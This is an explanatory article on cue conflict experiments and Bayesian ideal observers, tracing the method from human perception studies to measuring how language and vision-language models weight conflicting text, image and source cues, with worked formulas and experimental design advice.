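# Measuring whether language models combine conflicting evidence like ideal observers

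## Cue conflict experiments and the ideal observer

A cue conflict experiment measures how much a person or machine relies on each of several pieces of evidence. The experimenter presents two pieces that disagree slightly, by a known amount, and infers from the answer how much weight each one received. Perception researchers developed the method to study how people combine sight with touch or hearing. Since late 2025, other researchers have applied it to language models and to vision-language models, which also take in images. The results are usually compared with those of a Bayesian ideal observer, a mathematical model that combines evidence by the rules of probability.

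Two kitchen scales can illustrate the principle. A bag of flour weighs 500 grams on both. An experimenter secretly adjusts one scale to read 520, and a cook who weighs the bag on each writes down 505. The adjustment changed one reading by 20 grams and the answer by 5, so the adjusted scale had a quarter of the influence on the answer. Another cook, who has found the unadjusted scale erratic in the past, might write 515. The experimenter can infer how much each cook trusts each scale from these answers, even if the cooks can't describe it.

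Each reading here is a *cue*, a piece of evidence about the quantity or answer in question. The 20 grams are a *cue conflict*, a disagreement of known size that the experimenter introduces between cues on purpose. The first cook gave the adjusted scale a *cue weight* of 0.25. A cue weight is the share of a cue's displacement that shows up in a numerical answer, from 0 if the observer ignores the cue to 1 if the observer follows it entirely.

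Whether 0.25 was a sensible weight depends on how good the scales are. The *reliability* of a cue is how far an observer can trust it. If the cue estimates a number, its reliability is one over the variance of its errors, so widely scattered errors mean low reliability. If the cue points to one of several answers, its reliability is the probability that it is right. Experimenters use *single-cue trials*, which show one cue alone, to measure how well an observer reads that cue. The cook would weigh the bag many times on one scale, and the scatter of the answers would give the error variance. Researchers can use these measurements to calculate the responses of an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical reasoner that makes the best possible use of the cues under stated assumptions about their errors.

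### From dominance to weighting

Early experiments on conflict between the senses tested which sense dominates. *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* (Hershberger and Misceo, 1996) describes a 1964 experiment by the psychologists Rock and Victor. Participants held a 25-millimetre plastic square through a silk cloth, which hid the hand, while looking at the square for five seconds through a lens that made it look about 15.8 millimetres wide. They noticed nothing odd. When they then picked a matching square by touch from a set they could not see, their choices averaged 16.2 millimetres. This gives a cue weight of about 0.96 for sight, and Rock and Victor concluded that people settle such conflicts more or less completely in favour of vision.

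Ventriloquism seemed to support the same conclusion. The ventriloquist's voice appears to come from the puppet's moving mouth, just as voices in a cinema appear to come from the actors' lips rather than the loudspeakers. Researchers described this as vision capturing sound.

The dominance of sight over touch turned out to depend on the procedure. In 1966, Klein had people look at one peg while feeling another of a different diameter, mounted so that the two seemed to be a single object. Klein compared each person's answers with those they gave from sight alone and from touch alone, and computed a "visual capture score", an early form of cue weight that ran from 0 (answers match those from touch alone) to 1 (answers match those from sight alone). It averaged only 0.14 among the 18-year-olds. Hershberger and Misceo used a shrinking lens like Rock and Victor's and had each of 72 students examine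 the squares repeatedly. Whichever sense the students used to choose a match, touch or vision, was the one that dominated. The 1964 result may have occurred because people who were merely holding the square paid no attention to how large it felt, and later used touch only to match what they remembered seeing.

Another proposal was that the sense best suited to each kind of conflict settles it, so vision decides where something is and hearing decides when it happens. Alais and Burr (2019), in *Cue Combination Within a Bayesian Framework*, call this rule rigid because it fixes the dominant sense in advance, however good the evidence is on a given occasion. Under ordinary conditions, graded weighting favors the same sense, since people locate things more precisely by eye than by ear. The two accounts make different predictions when an experimenter degrades the better cue. Vision should still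 decide location under a fixed rule, whereas under graded weighting its influence should shrink as it becomes less reliable, and hearing or touch should gradually take over.

The ideal observer model specifies how much weight each cue should get. When two cues have independent errors, the ideal observer averages them, weighting each in proportion to its reliability. If one cue becomes noisier, the answer should therefore move toward the other. The combined estimate should also be more precise than an estimate from either cue alone, because independent errors partly cancel.

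The prediction about scatter matters because an observer can match the prediction about weights without combining the cues. Someone who goes by sight on 80% of trials and by touch on the rest will give the same average answer as someone who gives sight a weight of 0.8 on every trial. But their answers will scatter at least as much as they would with the better cue alone, so scatter below that level rules out this strategy.

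### Sight and touch: Ernst and Banks

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested both predictions on judgements of height, in an experiment that later work takes as its model. Observers looked at a virtual raised horizontal bar, felt it between thumb and index finger, or did both at once. They saw the bar as a pattern of dots on a screen, through glasses that gave an impression of depth, and felt it through two motorised devices that pushed back against their fingertips. A mirror hid the hand. With this setup, the experimenters could set the seen height and the felt height separately.

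The setup also let the experimenters degrade the picture by a controlled amount. They moved the dots at random toward or away from the viewer, over a range equal to 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3-centimetre step between the bar and its background. The touch signal stayed the same throughout.

In the single-cue trials, an observer saw or felt two bars one after the other, each for one second, and said which was taller. One bar was always 55 millimetres tall, and the other's height varied. Ernst and Banks defined the threshold as the height difference at which observers were right 84% of the time. This threshold is proportional to the spread of the observer's errors. The threshold for touch was roughly 4.7 millimetres. For sight, it rose from about 2.2 millimetres with a clean picture to about 11 millimetres with the noisiest one.

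These thresholds determine the ideal weights before any conflict trials. Error variance is proportional to the square of the threshold, so sight was about four and a half times as reliable as touch when the picture was clean, and an ideal observer would give sight a weight of about 0.82. Touch was more than five times as reliable as sight when the picture was noisiest, which lowers the ideal weight for sight to about 0.15.

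In the conflict trials, the observers saw and felt two bars. The first bar's seen and felt heights averaged 55 millimetres and differed by 0, 3 or 6 millimetres in either direction. The second bar's seen and felt heights were the same, and the experimenters varied that height to find where the two bars seemed equally tall. If the first bar looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52, and an observer judges it equal to a second bar of 57, the judged height is five sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen one, which gives sight a weight of 0.83.

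The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. The observers relied less on sight as the noise increased, going mostly by sight when the picture was clean, much as Rock and Victor's observers had, and mostly by touch when it was noisiest. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have set the weights anew within each one-second presentation, and they did so without being told whether their answers were right.

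Precision was also close to the prediction, although the predicted gain was small at both ends of the noise range. With a clean picture, the ideal observer's threshold is about 2.0 millimetres, compared with 2.2 for sight alone, and with the noisiest picture it is about 4.3, compared with 4.7 for touch alone. The gain is largest when the two cues are equally reliable, and even then it reduces the spread of errors only by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2). Shifts in the weights are much easier to detect, which is one reason researchers report them more often.

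Only four people took part. When Ernst and Banks questioned them afterwards, none had noticed any conflict between what they saw and what they felt. This was by design, since the two heights never differed by more than 11%. If the discrepancy is large, an observer may reasonably decide that one cue is faulty, or that the cues concern different things, and stop averaging them. Landy, Banks and Knill, in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, give the example of a surface that seems to face the viewer squarely, based on the difference between the two eyes' images, but seems to slant away by 60 degrees, based on its texture. An average of 30 degrees would agree with neither cue. A small conflict keeps the observer treating the cues as two measurements of one thing, which is necessary for inferring their weights from where the answer falls between them.

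### Sight and hearing: Alais and Burr

Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, extended Ernst and Banks's test from vision and touch to vision and hearing. Observers judged the position of a flash of light, a click, or both together, with the light displaced up to 5 degrees to one side and the click equally far to the other. When the light was a small blob, the click seemed to come from the light. When it was a blur 64 degrees wide, the light seemed to be where the click was, and for a blur of intermediate size the observers perceived something near the midpoint. For the blob that observers located about as well as the click, combined judgements were more precise than single-cue ones by a factor of 1.425, averaged over six observers, compared with 1.414 for the ideal observer. The gain was too small to establish for most of the observers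 individually, and a similar experiment by Battaglia and colleagues the year before had found that observers relied on vision more than the ideal weights allow.

Landy and colleagues defend the ideal observer as a standard even where people might fall short of it. To calculate one, a researcher has to state exactly what the task is and what information the observer has, so a shortfall may be a sign that the researcher has misdescribed the problem the observer is solving. They also expect people to come close to the ideal on tasks that have mattered for survival, since natural selection and learning during development both favour it. The argument from natural selection does not apply to a language model trained to predict text. For such a model, the ideal observer serves as a standard for comparison, and researchers have to measure how close the model comes to it in each experiment.

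### What counts as a cue for a language model

A language model receives its evidence in the prompt, the material it is given before it answers. Any part of the prompt that bears on the answer can serve as a cue, such as an image, a sentence, a retrieved document, the output of a software tool or a witness's report. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) stays close to laboratory studies of perception and gives models the same line both as a picture and in typed characters. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) pairs photographs with passages that contradict them, such as a photograph of a clear blue sky with a description of a grey one.

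The cue can also be somebody's opinion. One prompt in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a source's estimate of the probability of the next outcome and says that checks found the source's earlier reports accurate 95% of the time, or 55% in another version. The estimate is the cue, and the track record is information about its reliability. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, use "cue" more broadly to include the track record, the time of an event, and whether two reports come from the same observation.

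Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which does not reveal how the model weighted its evidence. If the image and the document in a prompt support the same answer, a model that ignores the image scores as well as one that uses both. If they support different answers, the model can err by misreading a cue, or by reading both correctly but giving one too much weight. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Grounding* that a model should follow a clear document when it can barely make out the image, but not when the image is clear and the document merely asserts the opposite.

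Models with similar accuracy can weigh text and images differently. Basavaraj and Chandel gave four open models 2,000 questions about photographs. When each photograph came with a correct document, InternVL3 and a small LLaVA model both answered about 93% of the questions correctly. The researchers then substituted documents with a false answer and compared the influence of text and image, adjusting for how strongly each affected the model on its own. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model favoured neither source beyond its strength as evidence. The ratio of text to image was 0.68 for InternVL3, which favoured the image, and 1.32 for the LLaVA model, which favoured the text. When the document was false, InternVL3 abandoned 35% of the answers it had previously got right, and the LLaVA model abandoned 71%.

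The same gap appears when sources have different track records. Zhang and colleagues described two sources that contradict each other, one with a better record, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could both identify the better source almost without error, and both answered every question correctly once a trusted check had settled the facts. When the facts were unsettled, swapping the records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices but did not change how often Qwen3.8-27B chose each answer. A test that scored only the settled cases would have rated the two models as equal.

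Much early work on vision-language models counted how often a model sided with each source when they conflicted. Some researchers reported a "blind faith in text", others a leaning toward images. Barua and colleagues compare this stage of the research to the years when psychologists asked which sense dominates. Such counts don't separate the strength of a cue from the weight the model gives it. If a model chooses the text's answer 80% of the time, the passages may have been clearer than the pictures, or the model may give text more influence than it deserves. Barua and colleagues found that a model can follow the text even while it weights visual evidence more heavily, because the text supplies stronger evidence. To separate strength from weight, the experimenter has to show the model the passage alone and the image alone before showing it both.

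## What weights an ideal observer would use

Suppose two instruments measure the length of the same rod. Instrument A reads 20 centimetres and instrument B reads 23. Past checks have shown that A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and B's have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. An ideal observer with no other information would estimate the length at 20.6 centimetres.

That answer assumes that both instruments are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero, and that their errors are independent of each other and normally distributed. Any of these assumptions can fail in an experiment with a language model, and the ideal weights can then change a great deal.

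### Two independent cues

Let w be the weight on B, which leaves 1 − w for A. The weights add up to 1 so that the average of two unbiased readings is also unbiased. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is the sum of the two error variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance = (1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 4 = 0.8 + 5(w − 0.2)²

The squared term on the right can't be negative, so the variance is smallest when w is 0.2. The ideal observer therefore gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, and its estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 23 = 20.6. This estimate has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The better instrument alone has a variance of 1, and the fall from 1 to 0.8 is the *precision gain*.

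For any two standard deviations a and b, the same calculation gives B a weight of

w = a² / (a² + b²)

B's weight is its share of the total reliability. A's reliability is 1/1² = 1 and B's is 1/2² = 0.25, so B's share is a fifth. Landy and colleagues extend the rule to any number of cues and add that the reliability of the estimate is the sum of the cues' reliabilities. An extra independent cue therefore always helps, however poor it is, provided the observer weights it correctly.

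Some simpler strategies are special cases of the weighted average. Maloney's lecture slides, *Cue Integration*, plot the variance against the weight, which gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point between the two ends. Relying on the best cue alone puts the observer at one end of the curve. Always trusting the same sense also puts the observer at an end, but regardless of which cue is better that day. Weighting the two instruments equally would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring B.

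Bayes' rule leads to the same estimate by another route. For each possible length s, the observer asks how probable the two readings would be if the rod were that long. This function of s is the *likelihood*. Independent cues have likelihoods that multiply, so their logarithms add, and with normal errors the sum (apart from a constant) is

−(s − 20)²/2 − (s − 23)²/8

The combined likelihood is a bell curve that peaks at s = 20.6 and has a variance of 0.8. The Bayesian approach is more general because it doesn't assume that the answer is an average. An observer can multiply likelihoods of any shape, including shapes for which averaging would be a mistake.

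### Shared errors and bias

If a technician set up both instruments with the same worn ruler, their errors would tend to go in the same direction. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, B's ideal weight becomes

w = (a² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

With a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, so B's weight is zero. B is still informative on its own, but adding it to A can't improve the estimate. In general, the less reliable cue gets zero weight when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

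Above that point, B's weight is negative. With a correlation of 0.8, it is −0.33 and the best estimate is 19, lower than either reading. B's errors are usually in the same direction as A's and larger, so if B reads higher than A, both are probably too high. Negative correlation raises B's weight, because the errors tend to cancel. At −0.5, the weight is 0.29 and the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 0.65.

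*Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories* (Bankieris, Bejjanki and Aslin, 2017) corrects for correlation by subtracting the same amount from each cue's reliability, which is the correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the two instruments with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.5 × √(1 × 0.25) = 0.25, which leaves A with 0.75 and B with 0. A language model faces the same problem when two documents repeat the same press release, because treating them as independent would give the press release too much weight.

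If B is known to read 2 centimetres too high on average, the ideal observer subtracts 2 from its reading before averaging, and the estimate becomes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 21 = 20.2. B's weight stays at 0.2 because a known bias does not make the corrected reading less precise. If nobody has checked B for bias, but instruments of its type have biases that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the observer should add the variance of those biases to B's error variance. This doubles B's error variance from 4 to 8 and lowers its weight from 0.2 to 0.11.

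An uncorrected bias also makes the estimate depend on which cues are available. Landy and colleagues imagine someone whose new spectacles make surfaces look 20 degrees more slanted than they are. If sight and touch are equally reliable, a surface with no slant seems slanted by 20 degrees when the person only looks at it, by 0 when they only touch it, and by 10 when they do both. *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults* (Negen, Slater and colleagues, 2022) calls the difference between the two single-cue answers a relative bias. An observer who has only those two cues can detect the difference but can't tell which cue is biased. Among 95 children aged 7 to 10, those with smaller relative biases gained more precision from having both cues.

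Ma and colleagues calculate a language model's ideal responses with two versions of an ideal observer. One uses only the variances of the model's text-only and image-only answers. The other first calibrates those answers and also allows for correlation between their errors.

### Priors and intervals

The observer may know something about the rod before reading either instrument, and this knowledge is called the *prior*. If the prior is a bell curve, the observer can treat it as one more cue. Suppose rods from this factory average 18 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2. The prior then has a reliability of 0.25, the same as B. The total reliability rises to 1.5, and the weights become 0.67 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.17 for the prior. The estimate moves down to 20.17, with a standard deviation of 0.82.

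A is still four times as influential as B, but their weights now add to only 0.83. A total below 1 may therefore mean that the observer is using a prior or a cue that the experimenter overlooked. Landy and colleagues describe this problem in studies of depth perception. When people view a simulated ridge on a computer display, other cues, such as the way the eye focuses, indicate that the screen is flat and make the ridge seem shallower.

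The prior should matter more when the evidence is less reliable. If B's standard deviation rose from 2 to 4, the weight on the factory average would rise from 0.17 to 0.19, and if A also became noisier, that weight would rise much further. Ma and colleagues test whether language models also rely more on the prior when the evidence gets worse. Each prompt includes the model's earlier trials, from which it could learn the usual range of the answers. The researchers make the evidence less reliable, for example by blurring the image, and check whether the answers move toward the middle of that range. They score only the direction of the change, because the right amount depends on how accurately each model can estimate the answer from the image.

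Prompts can also express uncertainty as a range. Suppose B's report is "between 21 and 25 centimetres". Read literally, the report gives a *uniform* likelihood, which is the same for every length in the range and zero elsewhere. Multiplying it by A's bell curve leaves only the part of the curve between 21 and 25. The most probable length is now 21, which an observer would choose if it cared only about being exactly right. To keep the squared error small, the observer would instead choose the average of the remaining curve, 21.53.

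Replacing the range with a bell curve that has the same midpoint and variance gives the wrong estimate. The variance of a uniform distribution is its squared width divided by 12, which is 1.33 here. B would then get a weight of 0.43, and the estimate would be 21.29, which is too low. With a wide range, the estimate is too high instead. If B's report were "between 16 and 30", nearly all of A's bell curve would fit inside the range, so the best estimate would stay at 20.00. The substitute bell curve would move it to 20.17, closer to the midpoint, even though B's report gives no reason to favor the midpoint over other values in the range.

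A range therefore has no single ideal cue weight. Moving the range of 21 to 25 up by 1 centimetre should raise the estimate by 0.85 centimetres, but moving the range of 16 to 30 up by the same amount should raise it by less than 0.01. The ideal estimate also depends on what the range means. If "between 21 and 25" is a 95% interval for a normal error, B's standard deviation is about 1.02 and the best estimate is 21.47. Unless the prompt defines the range, there is more than one ideal answer.

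### Large conflicts

The calculations so far assume that both instruments measured the same rod. If A reads 20 and B reads 30, the observer should start to doubt this. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built an ideal observer that takes the doubt into account. It considers two hypotheses, that the cues have one common cause or that they have separate causes, and starts with a prior probability for each. Then it works through these steps:

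1. It calculates how probable the two readings are under each hypothesis. Similar readings are much more probable if there is a common cause, and very different ones are more probable if there isn't.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of a common cause.
3. It makes two estimates, one that combines the cues and one that uses only the relevant cue.
4. It averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis.

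Suppose the rods in a workshop average 20 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10, and an observer estimating the length of A's rod is initially 90% sure that A and B measured the same rod. If B reads 23, the probability of a common cause rises to about 95% and the estimate is 20.56, close to the simple weighted average. If B reads 26, the probability falls to 57% and the estimate is 20.68, compared with 21.2 for simple averaging. If B reads 30, the probability is only 0.3%, so B's reading has almost no effect on the estimate, which is 20.01.

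B's influence thus depends on the size of the conflict, even though B's reliability stays the same. Körding and colleagues point out that fixed weights can't fully describe such an observer. They tested their model on 19 people, who saw a brief visual pattern and heard a burst of noise at the same moment, each from one of five positions, and reported both positions. With four fitted parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in the pooled responses, compared with 56% for a model that always combined the cues. The fitted prior probability of a common cause averaged only 0.28, which explains why sight influenced hearing less in this experiment than simple averaging would predict.

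A large conflict may also mean that one cue rests on a false assumption. Landy and colleagues give the example of an ellipse in the image on the retina. Such an ellipse is usually a circle seen at an angle, so its shape is a cue to the surface's slant. If the difference between the two eyes' images suggests nearly the same slant, the observer should average the two cues. If it suggests a very different slant, the object is probably a real ellipse, and the observer should ignore its shape when estimating slant. Both cues concern the same surface, so the observer doesn't need to suppose that they have separate causes.

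When a language model is given a photograph and a passage that conflict, the two may describe different scenes, or the passage may be wrong. A model that ignores the passage when the conflict is extreme could therefore be behaving ideally. An experimenter who uses large conflicts should state in the prompt that both cues concern the same thing before comparing the model's answers with a simple weighted average of the cues.

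### Evidence for a choice between answers

Answers such as "raven" and "crow" can't be averaged, so the ideal observer works with the probability of each answer. For example, the observer might use the two instruments to decide whether the rod is 20 or 22 centimetres long, considering both equally likely at first. A's reading of 20 is about 7.4 times as probable if the rod is 20 centimetres long as if it is 22. B's reading of 23 is about 2.7 times as probable if the rod is 22 centimetres long as if it is 20. Using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the initial odds in favour of 20 by 7.4 and divides them by 2.7.

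The natural logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities is their *log-odds*. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. A contributes 2 in favour of 20 centimetres and B contributes 1 against it, which leaves 1 in favour, or a probability of 73%. The observer would reach the same figure from the combined estimate of 20.6 and its variance of 0.8.

An *evidence weight* is the factor by which an observer multiplies a cue's log-odds before adding them to the rest. The ideal evidence weight is 1 for both instruments, whereas their ideal cue weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The two kinds of weight differ because the log-odds already reflect each reading's reliability. B contributes less than it would if it were more precise. An observer who gave B an evidence weight of 2 would get total log-odds of zero and be unable to decide.

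A cue's contribution also depends on which answers are possible. Bankieris and colleagues note that smell is a better guide than colour for telling coffee from black tea, but colour is better for telling coffee from a latte. Their formula for a cue's reliability in such a task divides the difference between the two categories' averages by the sum of the variance in the observer's perception and the variance within the categories. They taught people to sort combinations of tones and dots into two invented categories. The categories differed more in pitch than in number of dots, and participants gave pitch more weight than the precision of their hearing alone would justify. Their weights did not differ significantly from the ideal weights for the task.

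Many tests of language models use a source that simply names an answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, a study of how hints change models' answers to multiple-choice questions, derive the ideal response to such a source. Suppose that there are k options and that the source is right with probability r. When it is wrong, it picks each of the k − 1 wrong options equally often. If the named answer is correct, the source had a probability of r of naming it. If some other answer is correct, the probability was (1 − r)/(k − 1). Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives the shift in the log-odds of the named answer:

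shift = log((k − 1)r / (1 − r))

With four options and r = 0.95, the shift is log(57) = 4.04. An observer who initially gave the named answer a probability of 60% should raise it to 98.8%. With r = 0.05, the shift is log(0.158) = −1.85, and the same observer should lower it to 19%. A source that is right only 5% of the time gives useful evidence against whatever it names. At r = 0.25, which is chance for four options, the shift is zero.

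How much a report should shift the log-odds depends on the number of options as well as the source's accuracy. A source that is right half the time is useless on a question with two options. With four options, its report should shift the log-odds by log(3) = 1.10, because random guessing would be right only a quarter of the time. The shift is infinite if the accuracy is exactly 0% or 100%, because a single report then rules out the reported answer or proves it correct.

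Sources can also contradict each other. Suppose one source, right 95% of the time, says the bird in a photograph is a raven, and an independent source, right 80% of the time, says it is a crow. Jackdaw and magpie are the other two options, and all four are equally likely at first. The likelihoods are in the ratio 57 to 12 to 1 to 1, so the probability is 80% for raven, 17% for crow and 1.4% for each of the others. The ideal observer would choose raven, but it would be much less confident than if it had only the first source.

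### Errors that cluster

Real sources don't usually spread their errors evenly. Someone who mistakes a crow for another bird will probably call it a raven, and is unlikely to call it a magpie. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a more general formula that covers this case. The shift in the log-odds of the named answer against one particular alternative is

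shift = log(r / (1 − r)) − log(q)

where q is the probability that the source, when it errs and that alternative is the truth, names this answer. If the errors are evenly spread, q is 1/(k − 1) and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose a birdwatcher is right 95% of the time, whatever the bird, and that when they misidentify a crow, they call it a raven 90% of the time. If the birdwatcher says "raven", the log-odds of raven against crow should rise by 3.05, instead of the 4.04 for evenly spread errors. If they call a misidentified magpie a raven only 5% of the time, the log-odds of raven against magpie should rise by 5.94. The report also multiplies the odds of crow against magpie by 18, although the birdwatcher mentioned neither bird.

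Clustered errors can even reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose a birdwatcher choosing among four species is right 40% of the time, which is well above chance. If the errors are evenly spread, the report "raven" should raise the log-odds of raven by 0.69. But if 90% of this person's mistakes about crows are ravens, they say "raven" for 54% of crows and only 40% of ravens, so the report is evidence for crow over raven. The ideal response therefore depends on how the source's errors are distributed as well as on its accuracy, and the prompt has to include that distribution or let the model infer it.

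Under either formula, the shift doesn't depend on how plausible the observer already found the named answer. That plausibility is part of the initial log-odds, so including it in the shift would count it twice, as Kawada and Kellis point out. A second source adds its full shift only if its errors are independent of the first source's. If it always gives the same report as the first, it should add nothing. When numerical observations are partially correlated, the conclusion is similar to the one for the two instruments. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* concludes that, in a choice, positively correlated observations deserve less weight and negatively correlated ones more.

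### Whose reliability to use

All these formulas need a figure for each cue's reliability, and each way of obtaining it defines a different ideal observer. Researchers can use the cue's *true reliability*, which is how accurate it is in the experiment, its *stated reliability*, which is the reliability given in the prompt, or the precision of the model's answers when given that cue alone.

Suppose A's reading appears in the prompt as a typed number, which the model reads without error, and B's appears as a blurred photograph of a dial. The actual standard deviation of B's errors is 2, but the prompt gives it as 1. The model also misreads the dial, which adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. Given B's true reliability, the ideal weight for B is 0.2 and the estimate is 20.6. Given its stated reliability, B is as reliable as A, so the ideal weight is 0.5 and the estimate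 is 21.5. In single-cue trials, the model's estimates from B would have an error variance of 4 + 9 = 13, which gives an ideal weight of 0.07 and an estimate of 20.2. If the model gave B a weight of 0.2, that would be ideal by the first standard, too low by the second and too high by the third.

A test of whether a model uses the information in its prompt should calculate the ideal shift from the source's stated reliability. Guo and colleagues do this, and their formula assumes that the model accepts the prompt's description of the source, whether or not it is true. If a prompt describes a source as 95% accurate on questions with four options, but the experimenter has made it right only half the time, the ideal shift is 4.04 by the stated accuracy and 1.10 by the true one. A model could detect the difference only if it could check the source's answers or if the prompt included the source's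 track record.

The true reliability of the evidence determines which weights would make the answers most accurate, so it matters most to someone who plans to rely on a model. But using it to judge the model's reasoning is fair only if the model could have discovered it.

Experiments on perception mostly base the ideal weights on the observer's own precision, as Ernst and Banks did. Ma and colleagues do the same with language models, as do Xie and Alanwar (2026) with six vision-language models in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. This approach suits tasks in which the cue is exact and all the error comes from reading it, such as judging the position of a marker on a line. It penalises a model for failing to allow for its own imprecision, but not for the imprecision itself.

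A researcher can't measure that precision from scatter alone, because a model that gave the same answer whatever the picture showed would have no scatter and would look perfectly reliable. Landy and colleagues describe another problem, noise that enters after the observer has combined the cues. This noise doesn't affect the ideal weights, but it increases the errors on single-cue trials and makes the cues look more equally reliable. If it added a variance of 1 to each of the original instruments' answers, their variances would appear to be 2 and 5, and the calculated weights would be 0.71 and 0.29 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. A language model that rounded its final answer could produce a similar distortion.

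The precision of a cue may also change when another cue accompanies it. *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* proposes that a sound might make people more alert and so improve their vision, which could help explain why people in an experiment gave sight more than its calculated weight. Another proposed explanation is that people have learned from long experience to assume sight is reliable, and so overestimate its reliability in the laboratory. An observer with this belief could combine the cues correctly and still depart from the ideal weights, because it would be using the wrong reliability.

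People also seem to treat errors in a cue differently from errors in their own perception of it. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* reports an experiment in which participants located a target from a sound and a cloud of dots. In one condition, the cloud was centred on the target. In another, its centre was displaced from the target, which added an error that participants could not remove by looking more carefully. Participants gave the displaced cloud more weight than its total error justified. A language model could similarly give too much weight to a clearly printed figure from an inaccurate instrument.

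## How a weight is read from a model's answers

A researcher can measure a model's cue weights using only the prompts and the answers. As in Ernst and Banks's experiment, the researcher presents each cue alone first, then both together in conflict. In the complete version that Xie and Alanwar describe, a model estimates the position of a red marker on a line from 0 to 1. The prompt contains a picture of the line, a sentence giving the position as an exact value or a range, or both.

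### Single-cue trials and reliability levels

Xie and Alanwar ran 200 single-cue trials at each of six levels of picture quality and six levels of sentence precision. They degraded the picture by spreading the marker into an increasingly wide blob and adding pixel noise, and they widened the range in the sentence until it covered half the line. They used the average squared error at each level as the error variance when calculating ideal weights.

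The levels of degradation should differ only in how much information they remove. Barua and colleagues degraded a passage by replacing some of its words at random, and a word replaced at one level stayed replaced at every higher level. Otherwise, a passage with 40% of its words replaced might have kept a crucial word that the 20% version had lost. They also resized their images to about the same number of pixels. Their document scans originally had about 15 times as many pixels as their photographs, so a blur of 8 pixels would have damaged a photograph much more than a scan.

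Single-cue trials can also show whether a cue supports the answer the researcher expects. In Barua and colleagues' tests of four models, the undamaged passage alone led the model to prefer the passage's answer on 92 to 96% of examples, while the undamaged image alone led it to prefer the image's answer on only 69 to 91%. On examples where the image alone did not produce this preference, a model that chooses the passage's answer in a conflict may not have detected the image's answer at all.

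### Introducing the conflict

In the conflict trials, Xie and Alanwar set the sentence's value equal to the picture's or moved it by 0.05 or 0.10 in either direction. They told the models that both sources described the same marker. With 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations of levels, plus the single-cue trials, the experiment took 11,400 queries per model.

A larger conflict between the cues has a more visible effect on the answers, but it may also make the observer discard one of the cues. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* (Scarfe, 2022) repeats the usual advice for studies of perception, which is to use a conflict of 1 to 1.5 just noticeable differences and never more than 2. A just noticeable difference is √2 times the standard deviation of the observer's errors. If that standard deviation is 0.05, the conflict should be between about 0.07 and 0.11.

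Conflicts in a single direction can give the wrong weight if the observer is biased. Suppose cue B is at 0.50 and cue A is at 0.60, and a model gives A a weight of 0.7 but also adds 0.02 to every answer. It answers 0.59, which is nine tenths of the way from B to A. If the researcher moves A to 0.40 instead, the model answers 0.45, which is half the way. The average of these two fractions is the correct weight, 0.7, because the bias raises one as much as it lowers the other. Scarfe shows that a bias can even hide a one-sided conflict completely. For two equally reliable cues, this happens when the bias in one is equal and opposite to the experimenter's displacement of the other.

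Language models can also favour whatever comes first or last in the prompt, or a particular answer label. *Human aversion?* (2025), a study of how a language model weighs predictions from human and machine advisers, varied the order of the advisers for this reason. Barua and colleagues always put the image before the passage, so any preference for later material would count as extra weight on text. In a separate check with multiple-choice questions, they asked each question twice, swapping the two answer letters the second time. The models chose the same answer both times for only 75 to 80% of the questions.

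Guo and colleagues instead shuffle the options once and keep that order with and without the hint, so a constant preference for one letter affects both measurements and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### Estimating a cue weight

On one trial, the weight on A is the share of the distance from B to A that the answer covers:

weight on A = (answer − B) / (A − B)

If A is at 0.60 and B is at 0.50, an answer of 0.57 gives A a weight of 0.7. A single trial measures this weight poorly. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the conflict between A and B is 0.1, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which is half the range from ignoring A to following it entirely.

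Averaging over n independent trials divides the error by the square root of n:

standard error = answer noise / (conflict × √n)

With 100 trials, the standard error is 0.05/(0.1 × 10) = 0.05. A measured weight of 0.7 then has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 0.8, which rules out equal weighting but does not distinguish 0.7 from an ideal weight of 0.75. Halving the error would take four times as many trials or twice the conflict.

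When the size of the conflict varies, a regression makes better use of the trials than an average of the single-trial weights. The researcher fits a straight line to all the answers:

answer − B = c + w(A − B) + error

The slope w is the weight on A, and the constant c captures any bias that is the same on every trial. A weight from a conflict of 0.05 is twice as noisy as one from a conflict of 0.1. A simple average still counts every trial equally, while the regression counts larger conflicts more. With 100 trials at each size and the same answer noise as before, the regression has a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.056 for the average.

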